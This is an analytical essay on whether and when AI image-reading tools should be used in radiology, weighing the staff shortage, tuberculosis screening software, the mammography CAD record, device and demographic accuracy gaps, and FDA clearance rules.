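Britain has the most complete figures on the shortage of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists, the specialty's professional body, surveys the head of every UK radiology department each year, and all of them replied to the latest survey. Its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, reports a 32% shortage of consultants, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts a 40% shortage by 2030. In England, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9% in a year, while the UK's consultant workforce grew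 by 4.3%.

More than a million imaging studies missed the 28-day reporting target in 2024/25. Of the department heads, 79% knew of patients who had got worse because of delays caused by short staffing, though only 10% said this had happened to many patients. The Royal College of Radiologists says in *‘Alarm bells should be ringing’*, a statement issued with the census, that each month's delay in starting cancer treatment can raise the risk of death by around 10%.

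That last figure allows a rough comparison between a late reading and a less accurate one. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, each with a 30% risk of dying if treatment starts promptly. If their scans wait a month for a radiologist, the risk rises to 33%, and 33 die. Suppose instead that software reads every scan on the first day but misses five cancers that the radiologist would catch. If those five are found six months later, when the risk is 53%, about 31 patients die, two fewer than if all 100 had waited for the radiologist.

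Using the software to sort the queue does slightly better. If a radiologist immediately reads the 95 cancers it flags and the other five wait two months, about 30 patients die. Delay is therefore a good reason to let software sort scans and a weaker one to let it report them, provided it doesn't flag so many healthy people that the flagged scans also face a long wait.

American forecasts are less alarming, and they differ. Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), warns of a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. That is hard to believe, since *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* counted only 37,482 radiologists treating patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, in 2023. The number probably comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), whose *US physician shortage growing* projected a shortage of 17,100 to 41,900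 for a group of "other specialists" that also includes pathologists, neurologists and psychiatrists. For the same group, AAMC's *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024) projects between a shortage of 19,500 and a surplus of 4,300 by 2036.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) expects the US shortage of radiologists to stay "fairly static" until 2055, with about 21% more radiologists and 17% to 25% more scans, depending on the type of scan. It also cites a federal forecast that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038.

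Many who publish these numbers have a stake in them. The British college wants more training places, and Harrison.ai had petitioned the FDA to let some tools skip premarket review. The counts of late reports are harder to dispute than the staffing shortfall, which depends on the college's own view of safe staffing.

### Do the tools save time?

A shortage of radiologists is a reason to use AI only if AI reduces their work. Langlotz said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down, because someone has to work out which flags are false. He was more hopeful about drafting tools, which save the radiologist from writing from scratch.

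The census supports his view on detection. Among departments that use AI to help interpret images, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. Drafting tools did better, with 24% of the departments using them reporting less work and the rest reporting no change. But only 11% of the roughly 160 departments in the census use them, so that 24% is about four departments.

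Even a good drafting tool would make up only part of the shortage. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting. If drafts cut all reporting time by 15.5%, the saving Northwestern Medicine measured for X-rays, they would free about 7% of the working week, equivalent to about 360 of the 2,313 missing consultants. Using AI to sort mammograms cut reading by 44% in the MASAI trial, but mammograms are a much smaller part of the work.

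The shortage of radiologists is therefore a better reason to use tools that reduce the number of images they read than tools that give them more to look at. The case is strongest for autonomous reading, where a person is least likely to catch a mistake.

Hospitals could also ease the shortage by hiring more consultants and ordering fewer unnecessary scans. UK hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff, enough to pay 3,033 consultants. The college says that doctors order too many scans that don't help patients, and that CT scans from emergency departments doubled in seven years while attendances per person stayed level. New consultants take nearly six years to train, so there is still a case for using software in the meantime. But although the college has made the shortage argument more fully than anyone, it recommends that "Tools not proven to improve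 quality of care should not be used."

### When nobody would read the image

British hospitals have their CT scans read late or at extra cost, and outside companies already report about 28% of them. In some places no qualified person reads the image at all, so a mediocre tool is more likely to improve on current care there.

Suppose a mobile clinic X-rays 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity finds 18 of them and sends 294 healthy people for a further test. An expert with 95% sensitivity who can reach only a quarter of the people finds about five cases. The expert would have to reach about 95% of the people to find as many cases as the tool.

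| | X-rays the expert reads | Cases found | Healthy people sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, reaching a quarter | 250 | 5 | 25 |
| Tool alone | 0 | 18 | 294 |
| Tool first, expert reads 250 of the 312 flagged | 250 | 14 | 24 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the expert clears 90% of healthy people. That rate is optimistic for the bottom row, because the healthy people the tool flags tend to have odd-looking lungs.

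The tool's lead depends on how the clinic follows up on the people it flags. If the clinic can do only 100 further tests and chooses people without regard to their scores, it finds about six cases, barely more than the expert alone. The plan in the bottom row is then better, as it finds 14 cases with 38 tests.

### Tuberculosis software

Situations like this led the World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) to recommend allowing software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the evidence for it as low-certainty. The need was clear, as health services never diagnosed or recorded about 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023.

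WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how its panel decided. The panel compared three programs without knowing their brand names. Each was set to flag 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and the panel looked at how many people without the disease it cleared. Results for both the software and the human readers varied widely from place to place, and they overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between the two. The panel added that the comparison might understate the software's advantage, because in many clinics a general practitioner with no radiology training reads the X-ray.

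WHO recommended tuberculosis software that appeared to match people on a single question, one that a laboratory test could answer. The software is often cited as a precedent for using AI early, but it is a weaker one than it looks because it was not known to be worse than people.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested the program CAD4TB on X-rays from community screening in South Africa, taken from 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without. WHO's target for a screening test was at least 90% sensitivity with at least 70% specificity, but at 90% sensitivity CAD4TB's specificity was only 44.9%. It did worse in people with HIV, who are more likely to die of tuberculosis, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.85 in people without HIV.

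An expert who read the same X-rays also missed the target. When any abnormality counted as a flag, the expert had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 49.8%. At about the same sensitivity, the software had a slightly higher specificity of 54.1%.

Scott and colleagues also modelled the results of each approach among 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis. In one, everyone received Xpert, a sputum test that detects the bacterium's DNA. In the others, only people the software flagged received it.

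| | Sputum test for everyone | Software first, low threshold | Software first, maker's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputum tests | 10,000 | 5,545 | 1,082 |
| Cases found | 65 | 59 | 40 |
| Healthy people wrongly diagnosed | 198 | 109 | 20 |
| Cost per case found and treated | $4,698 | $3,745 | $2,207 |

Testing everyone finds the most cases among these 10,000 people, but software would find more cases for the same money. The $305,338 that universal testing costs would pay to screen about 13,900 people at the low threshold and find 82 cases. At the maker's threshold it would cover 34,300 people and find 137 cases, even though the software would miss more than a third of the people with tuberculosis and Xpert would miss some of those the software flagged. These figures leave out the cost of bringing so many more people to the clinic, which could be large. This is still the clearest numerical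 case for using a weak tool, because a tool that misses many patients can find more cases on a fixed budget if it is cheap enough to screen more people.

WHO (2025) has since revised its targets, and a highly sensitive screening test now needs at least 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, according to Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda with another program, qXR, and asked for sputum only when its score was at least 0.1 out of 1. The estimate of its sensitivity therefore depends on how common tuberculosis was among the people they didn't test. If 0.1% of them had it, the software's sensitivity at that threshold was 89.9%, almost on target. If 0.3% did, which is the national average, it was 74.5%. A programme that tests only the people its software flags can't tell which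 figure is right.

Even when a radiologist reads the X-ray, the reading may be poor. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran software over stored X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township facilities around Yichang, in China. Laboratory or tissue tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of them. The software flagged 229 of these, including all 70 that the radiologists' original reports had identified. Part of that gap arises because a report that suspected another infection and advised a follow-up counted as a miss. But tuberculosis was confirmed in only 1.7% of all the people the software flagged, against 10.3% of those the radiologists flagged.

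EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved six products in June 2025 to help detect TB, but none for children under 15. Anyone the software flags still needs a confirming test before treatment.

The best objection is that such software checks for only one disease. A chest X-ray can also show lung cancer or heart failure, and WHO had no data on how well the programs distinguish other diseases. A person who feels well and is screened at a market stall is no worse off for a missed cancer than if they had not been screened, but a patient who came to a clinic with a cough may go home wrongly believing that their lungs have been fully checked. WHO also notes that the ethical consequences of a miss differ between people who sought care and people who did not.

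The lack of anyone to read a scan supports letting AI read it alone if the task is narrow and a follow-up test can confirm the result. This argument is weak in a hospital that can send the scan to a radiologist elsewhere.

### A weaker tool beside an expert

As the worked example of 100 patients showed, a tool less accurate than a radiologist can still improve the radiologist's results, as long as the radiologist doesn't dismiss its correct flags or read less carefully when it flags nothing.

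By this argument, a tool should be judged by whether radiologists do better with it than without it, not by whether it matches them. A trial can show this however well the tool performs alone. The argument applies only to tools that assist radiologists, because the gain comes from the radiologist and the tool missing different things, so it does not support having the tool read alone.

Extra flags also take time to check, which weakens the argument that the tools would relieve a shortage of radiologists. In Yichang, adding the software's flags to the radiologists' own would have raised the number of cases found from 70 to 229. It would also have added 12,877 people to follow up, or 81 for each extra case. If radiologists had reviewed the flags and kept only the patients they had originally suspected, the total would have stayed at 70, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The software's benefit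 there depends on radiologists reconsidering thousands of patients they had not suspected, or on giving those patients a sputum test, even though nearly all the flags are wrong.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Waiting for better evidence also harms people. Harrison.ai argues that each month's delay to a comprehensive tool leaves patients in poorly served areas without help that is routine in other countries. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI. At that rate, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers if it delayed adopting AI by a year. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, and later screening would catch others.

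Nobody could have made this calculation before the trial, because waiting harms patients only if the tool works. Supporters usually ask to use a tool before anyone knows whether it does. Someone using the same reasoning would have counted patients harmed by delaying the chest X-ray software tested in a Korean emergency department, but that software turned out to make no difference to doctors' accuracy.

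A better version of the argument is that some failures appear only in use. Vara makes this case for its autonomous mammography software, because accuracy can shift with new machines, new sites or a wider age range of women. Its system tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates and returns the site to full human reading when they leave set limits. This is a sensible precaution, but a woman whose cancer the software misses may not be diagnosed for a year or more, so the system can be slow to detect the most serious mistakes.

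Many failures can also be found without exposing patients to them. CAD4TB's maker set its threshold at 50 out of 100, where it caught 62% of the South African cases. It needed a threshold of 5 to catch 90%. Scott and colleagues found this on stored X-rays, and a clinic could run the same test before acting on any results. Tests on stored images can't show how doctors respond to the output, or how well the tool works when patients and machines later change.

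The case for using the software immediately is strongest for tuberculosis screening in a district with no radiologist. Someone the software wrongly clears is no worse off than if nobody had looked, as long as staff don't tell them that their lungs are healthy. A sputum test rules out most of the false positives, and testing a sample of the people the software clears would show how many cases it misses. In a hospital with radiologists, a patient whom autonomous software wrongly clears loses a reading that might have found the disease. There, the harm from waiting justifies a quick trial rather than immediate use.

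A trial need not delay a tool's use. No health service can install software everywhere in the same month, so it can randomise the order in which hospitals get it, as the four Houston stroke hospitals did for their alerts, and compare the hospitals that have the software with those still waiting. The Ugandan screening data also come from a randomised trial, so researchers can measure a tool's effect while people are using it, even where readers are scarcest.

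## What is the case for waiting?

American hospitals adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an early marking tool for mammograms, before anyone had shown that it helped patients, and researchers later found no benefit. The FDA approved CAD in 1998. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, but Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of those taken from Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives these figures and puts the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

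### What CAD did in practice

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in everyday use, which found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately overall with the software, as the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts. The study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 community facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed the same CAD product during those years, so the researchers could compare their results before and after.

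| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), the facilities called back about 310 more women per 10,000 mammograms, did 29 more biopsies and found 0.5 more cancers. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD were from women with cancer. With so few cancers, the study could also have missed a modest real gain.

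Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD on digital mammograms, even when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Their study addressed two possible objections to the earlier results, that the mammograms were on film and that the radiologists were new to CAD. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was about 91.5% either way, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups.

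Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others, so differences between sites may explain part of the gap.

Before its release, commercial CAD consistently flagged more cancers than radiologists did in test sets with many cancers, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. Screening is harder because cancers are so rare. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic claim, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to act on that one correct mark.

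Fenton responded to the 2015 study by calling on Congress to end Medicare's coverage of CAD. As MDedge reports, he also wanted society to wait for large studies to prove that new medical technology works in practice before investing broadly in it.

### Do today's tools escape the comparison?

CAD programmers had to write down what a suspicious speck of calcium looks like, while today's machine-learning programs learn this from examples, as *Expanding Horizons* explains. That is a reason to expect better results, but it doesn't show that patients get them.

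The trials of AI are better evidence than the record of computer-aided detection (CAD), the earlier software. In MASAI, radiologists using AI recalled about 15 more women per 10,000 than the usual two radiologists did, and found 14 more cancers. With CAD, the seven American facilities recalled 310 more women per 10,000 and found only 0.5 more cancers. Doubts may remain about overdiagnosis and the effect on deaths, but software that sorts mammograms in a European screening programme is not repeating CAD's poor results.

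But CAD had a successful randomised trial too. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, from 2008, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to double reading. The trial compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. Most American mammograms had only one reader, so it didn't show whether hospitals there would get better results by adding CAD.

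MASAI also compared its AI group with double reading, so an American hospital that bought AI because of its results would be assuming that they apply to single reading, the usual American practice. AI-STREAM, the Korean study of single readers, fits American practice better, but it wasn't randomised.

Most other tools have less evidence behind them. Fracture software, for instance, has good results on a test set but no trial showing that patients did better, which is roughly where CAD stood in 1998.

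### Accuracy that doesn't travel

Different makes of mammography machine process the same X-ray signal differently, so a tumour may have different contrast or sharpness on a make that the program wasn't trained on. The program still produces a score, but the same score may now correspond to a different likelihood of cancer.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial program, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, taken on three makes of machine. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold for all the machines together was 23.

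| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Share flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Sensitivity at the machine's own best threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The program scored the typical cancer far above the threshold on images from Siemens and GE machines but only just above it on images from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips mammograms, but only four of the 82 they had found on the others. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the company had trained the program mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

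Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 recovered four of the 12 cancers. A lower threshold corrects for scores that have all shifted downwards, but it doesn't help where the program is worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Blum and colleagues suggest some machines may be unsuitable for the software altogether. They also warn that a radiologist used to Siemens scores could find a Philips score of 28 reassuring.

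The Philips figures rest on only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity at the shared threshold could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The images themselves were readable, since the two radiologists caught 94% of the same cancers. (That comparison flatters them, because most of the cancers on the list are ones they found.)

A hospital can run into the same problem without buying a new machine. At a Scottish screening service, an update to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the share of women an AI program would have recalled, although the AI itself had not changed. The radiologists' recall rate barely changed. In Kelly and colleagues' British study, Google's tool would have recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those screened on the older one. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of them in the UK screening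 programme, and found that settings and software versions varied between sites and over time, but it didn't test whether this affected AI tools' results.

The usual reply, that radiologists vary too, is true. *Automated Breast Image Classification Using Features from Its Discrete Cosine Transform* cites a study in which individual doctors' sensitivity on mammograms ranged from 29% to 97%, though some of that spread must be due to chance, since many doctors see few cancers. Machine settings affect radiologists' accuracy as well as AI's, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. Kelly and colleagues found that human readers became better at clearing healthy women between 2016 and 2023, so the standard the tool had to meet also changed.

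Hospitals can detect a loss of accuracy at a new site early. In St. Gallen the program flagged 5% of mammograms on one machine and more than 20% on the others, a difference that anyone counting flags would notice within weeks, long before any missed cancer came to light. The risk of such a loss is therefore a good reason to test a tool locally before using it and after every change of equipment, but not to wait years.

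### Unequal errors

A drop in accuracy for one group of patients is harder to notice than a general drop, because overall accuracy may still look fine. The main worry is underdiagnosis, where a tool calls a sick person healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) raised this concern about patients whom health services already serve badly, including women, Black patients and poorer people.

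Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a newer kind of research model that learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of disease labels. People had hoped that this would spare it the biases of human labelling. On 666 X-rays it was as accurate as three radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But its rate of missed disease varied much more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did.

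The researchers then checked 48 findings in a Spanish collection of X-rays. For 31 of them, the program's miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points. The largest gap, for multiple nodules, was 24 points, but only 102 images showed that finding, so chance could account for much of it. The gaps by age were wider, with miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and for those over 80 differing by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings.

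In a large Boston collection, the program wrongly cleared women, younger patients and Black patients more often than others, and Black women more often still. These groups also tended to get fewer false alarms. This pattern can arise even if the program reads every group's X-rays equally well. For example, if it scored every woman five points lower than a man with the same lungs, it could still tell sick women from healthy ones as well as it can with men. But with the same cutoff for both sexes, it would miss more sick women and wrongly flag fewer healthy ones.

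This is what happened with the Philips machines, and a separate threshold for each group would fix much of the problem. But a hospital would then read identical images differently depending on a patient's sex or race, which many doctors and patients would find hard to accept. Other results suggest that thresholds aren't the whole explanation. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review from June 2026, describes a test in which performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. The measure was sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, so fewer false alarms had not made up for the missed cases.

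CheXzero could also be trained to identify a patient's sex, age and, to some extent, race from the X-ray. When radiologists tried to identify race, they did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suspect that this information contributes to the gaps, but they haven't shown that it does.

Results for other tools are more reassuring. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation in Google's mammography tool. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, a July 2026 test of general-purpose models, found mostly modest differences between women and men. But a finding of no difference is often weak evidence. The British study included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, while Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group.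 At British detection rates, that would mean screening 19,000 to 25,000 women in each group, more than most hospitals will ever see.

Supporters of earlier use reply that radiology already serves these patients badly. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) cites American studies in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to get imaging in emergency departments, and less likely to get a prostate MRI after a worrying blood test. But reading images more accurately does nothing for someone who never has a scan. The argument is stronger at places such as the South African and Ugandan screening sites, where the software comes with an X-ray that people would not otherwise have had. In a hospital where radiologists already read every image, Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that replacing them with a program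 like CheXzero would widen the gaps in diagnosis.

### The same mistake everywhere

Hospitals employ different radiologists, whose mistakes differ. If many hospitals buy one program, they share its mistakes.

A program that misses as many cancers as radiologists do can still do worse over repeated screening. Suppose each misses 25 of every 100 cancers. The radiologists miss cancers at random, while the program always misses the same kind of tumour, which makes up a quarter of the total. At the next round of screening, a different radiologist finds about 19 of the 25 missed cancers, but the program misses all 25 again. A woman who goes to another hospital for a second opinion gets the same answer if that hospital uses the same program.

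Real cases lie between these extremes. Some tumours are hard for every radiologist, and a tumour that grows between rounds may become visible to the program. But programs and people tend to miss different cancers, as Google's tool and the British radiologists did. The danger of shared mistakes is therefore greatest in autonomous reading, where no person checks the image for cancers the program missed. Kelly and colleagues cite the experience with CAD in warning that blind spots could go unnoticed, with implications they call "profound at scale".

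One argument against waiting is that a developer who discovers a blind spot in an AI tool can correct it in every hospital with one update, while no one can retrain thousands of radiologists quickly. A shared mistake is also easier to discover if hospitals pool their cases. If a blind spot affects one woman in 10,000, a service that screens 10,000 women a year sees about one such miss a year and puts it down to bad luck. A hundred services together see about a hundred, which makes the pattern obvious. At present, however, health services collect such cases well for few diseases.

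### Little evidence after release

When a maker learns of a serious defect, it may recall the product, which means correcting or withdrawing it. The number of recalls is an unreliable measure of how often AI tools fail, because it depends on people noticing and reporting failures. A radiologist who reports an image as normal and learns a year later that the patient has cancer will usually assume it was an ordinary miss, and the record may not show that the software contributed.

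In the United States, doctors are largely free to choose whether to report harm from the medical devices they use. In February 2026, the National Center for Health Research, an American think tank that often presses for stricter device regulation, opposed a petition to the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. Its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argues that voluntary reporting and the shortage of good studies after release often make it impossible to know whether a device has a significant history of problems. A short list of known failures is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

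The same comment cites a 2025 analysis in *JAMA Network Open*, which found that many of the AI devices the FDA had cleared lacked robust testing on outside patients. It also cites a 2024 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which found that randomised trials of AI remained limited and that evidence of better patient outcomes was only emerging. MASAI's final results came out later, but they cover only one use of one program.

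Breast screening is unusual because cancer registries record which women later develop breast cancer. Researchers used these registries to show that computer-aided detection (CAD) wasn't working, but their results came nine and 17 years after the FDA approved it. Usually no similar registry covers fractures or lung clots missed in emergency departments, so a similar failure there could last longer.

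### Finding more than patients need

A tool that finds more disease looks successful from the first day. Overdiagnosed patients never find out, and may be grateful for their treatment. Overdiagnosis therefore produces no complaints or incident reports, which makes it unusually hard to spot after release.

In Lehman and colleagues' data, radiologists found 1.2 in situ cancers per 1,000 mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 0.9 without it. They found 2.9 invasive cancers per 1,000 with CAD and 3.0 without. At those rates, reading a million mammograms with CAD would give about 300 more women a diagnosis of in situ cancer but would find no more invasive cancers, which are more likely to kill. Some in situ cancers become invasive, so a few of those women may benefit.

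Today's mammography tools seem to do better. Kelly and colleagues calculated that if Google's tool had replaced the second of two human readers, the combination would have found 231 cancers that the two radiologists missed. Of these, 93% were in the higher-risk category. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because that category includes every invasive cancer, however slow-growing. The unexplained excess of 65 cancers in MASAI's AI group remains the best reason for caution.

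Screening without AI also leads to overdiagnosis, and a programme could limit the added harm by raising the tool's threshold. But to choose that threshold well, it would need to know which of the extra cancers would cause harm if left untreated, and only long follow-up of comparable groups of women can establish that.

### Losing the comparison

A tool is hard to test fairly once nearly everyone uses it. In the American registries that Lehman and colleagues studied, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD during the study used it for about 88% of them. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues estimated that a firm answer on how CAD affects sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read without it. A few years later, that would have meant asking many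 radiologists to turn off software that their hospitals were being paid to use.

Supporters of early use can answer that trials are still possible in places that adopt slowly, as those in Norway, Australia and the UK show. Since products change every year or two, researchers can also randomise hospitals to use either an old version or a new one. That would show whether the new version is better, but not whether either one helps.

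A trial is easiest to run when the evidence for a tool is weakest, so whoever pays for the tool has a good deal of influence over whether the trial happens. In 2002 Medicare paid extra for CAD generally, though it could have limited the payment to facilities that took part in a comparison of CAD with ordinary reading. Thirteen years later, Fenton was still asking Congress to end the extra payment.

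## What must a maker show before a tool can be sold?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for reading medical images usually has to convince the FDA that the software is about as safe and effective as a product already on the market. The company doesn't have to show that the software reads as well as a radiologist. European and British rules don't require that either, though they work differently.

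### Clearance by comparison

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, which the FDA described in a 2025 Federal Register notice. Class I devices need only follow general rules, such as product registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III covers devices that support life or could do serious harm, and for which those controls would not give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness. Their makers need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

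Most image-reading software is in class II. Before selling it, the maker must send the FDA a notification called a 510(k), and the FDA must find the software "substantially equivalent" to a device that is already legally on sale. Roughly, this means the new device must have the same purpose as the old one and be as safe and effective, even if its technology is different. The maker of a new lung-clot detector might compare it with an earlier detector, whose maker had compared it with an even older device.

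A stricter device class does not guarantee a useful product. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms as a class III device in 1998, and later studies found that it did not help patients. The agency moved this type of software to class II only in January 2020, in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020).

The special controls require makers of software that marks or rates findings to show that radiologists read images more accurately with it. Makers of triage tools must instead show that the software picks out urgent scans and does so quickly.

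### The reader study

To show that people read better with a tool, makers usually run a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without it. The two readings are often some weeks apart so that the radiologists forget the cases. Statisticians then compare the average AUCs, and must account for chance, because different radiologists or different images would have given a somewhat different result.

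If radiologists have an AUC of 0.82 alone and 0.86 with a tool, the tool can pass even if its own AUC is only 0.79. Conversely, the software in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues read better than most radiologists but didn't improve their average accuracy, which would have counted against it.

When a radiologist always checks a tool's output, this is a better test than whether the tool matches radiologists, though it has the same weaknesses as any test on selected images.

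### Changes agreed in advance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or accuracy. This requirement discourages updates, and the radiologists' society RSNA (2026) points out that leaving software "locked" while patients and scanners change can be dangerous.

The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes a future change, how it will test the new version and what result that version must reach. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can release the update without another clearance. For instance, the maker of the mammography program that scored Philips images too low could plan to retrain it on more of them, and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity reached a stated figure on unseen Philips mammograms and did not fall on images from other machines. Such a plan covers improvements to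 a cleared product, but not a change of purpose, such as turning a fracture detector into a lung cancer detector.

These plans are voluntary, but RSNA wants the FDA to make them compulsory. RSNA also wants makers to publish version histories and keep old versions available, so that a hospital can check whether an update caused a change in results.

### A thousand clearances

The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 1,094 for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. All but 54 of the 1,430 came through the 510(k) route. Some of the radiology devices only sharpen images or take measurements rather than reading the images.

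The evidence behind these products is mostly thin. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) explains that the FDA's 510(k) route usually requires no clinical trials. RSNA told the FDA that trials following patients forward in time remain relatively rare, and that developers train most imaging models on stored data alone. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, about five a week, and no plausible programme of randomised trials could match that pace.

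### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to let experienced makers skip the 510(k), its review before sale, for some new products. A company with one clearance for a tool that marks or diagnoses findings could have sold others of those types without that review, and a company with a cleared triage tool could have sold more triage tools. These types make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

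In return, makers would have monitored their tools after release, let hospitals export the AI's results, and sold only to sites that trained their staff. Users would have had to be qualified to read the images without the software. All the existing special controls would have stayed in force, so a maker would still have had to run its reader study, but the FDA would not have examined the study before the tool went on sale.

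The law allows such exemptions if the FDA decides that a 510(k) is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. Among other things, the agency considers whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. If the FDA had not answered within 180 days, the petition would have counted as granted.

Harrison.ai complained that American patients get less capable software than patients elsewhere. It sells a program abroad that checks an image for more than 100 findings, while its nine American clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and head CT scans. It says AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It also says that some makers drop findings from a product to get it through review, and that the FDA does not track this (*Closing the AI Innovation Gap*).

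The company blames reader studies in particular, which require many readings. In the fracture study by Guermazi and colleagues, 24 doctors each read 480 examinations twice, for a total of 23,040 readings. If a maker wanted to test 100 findings and needed 50 images of each, with no overlap, 24 radiologists would each read 5,000 images twice, for a total of 240,000 readings. At half a minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or about 83 per radiologist. This is expensive for a small company but possible. Finding 50 confirmed examples of each rare condition is probably harder, and a test of the software alone would need those too.

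The FDA has cleared a program that looks for 14 conditions on one CT scan, as Blake (2026) describes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Because it is a triage tool, its maker did not have to show that radiologists read better with it. That fits Harrison.ai's claim that the reader study is the obstacle.

### What the radiologists wanted

The American College of Radiology (2026) asked its members about the petition, reported their worries and listed the changes it would want if the FDA granted it.

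The college wanted the earlier clearance to be relevant to the new tool, partly out of worry that a company might get an easy product cleared to gain an exemption for a hard one. Clearance for a program that marks findings on chest X-rays, which are single flat images, should not exempt one that marks them on chest CT, and clearance for a narrow program should not exempt a general-purpose model.

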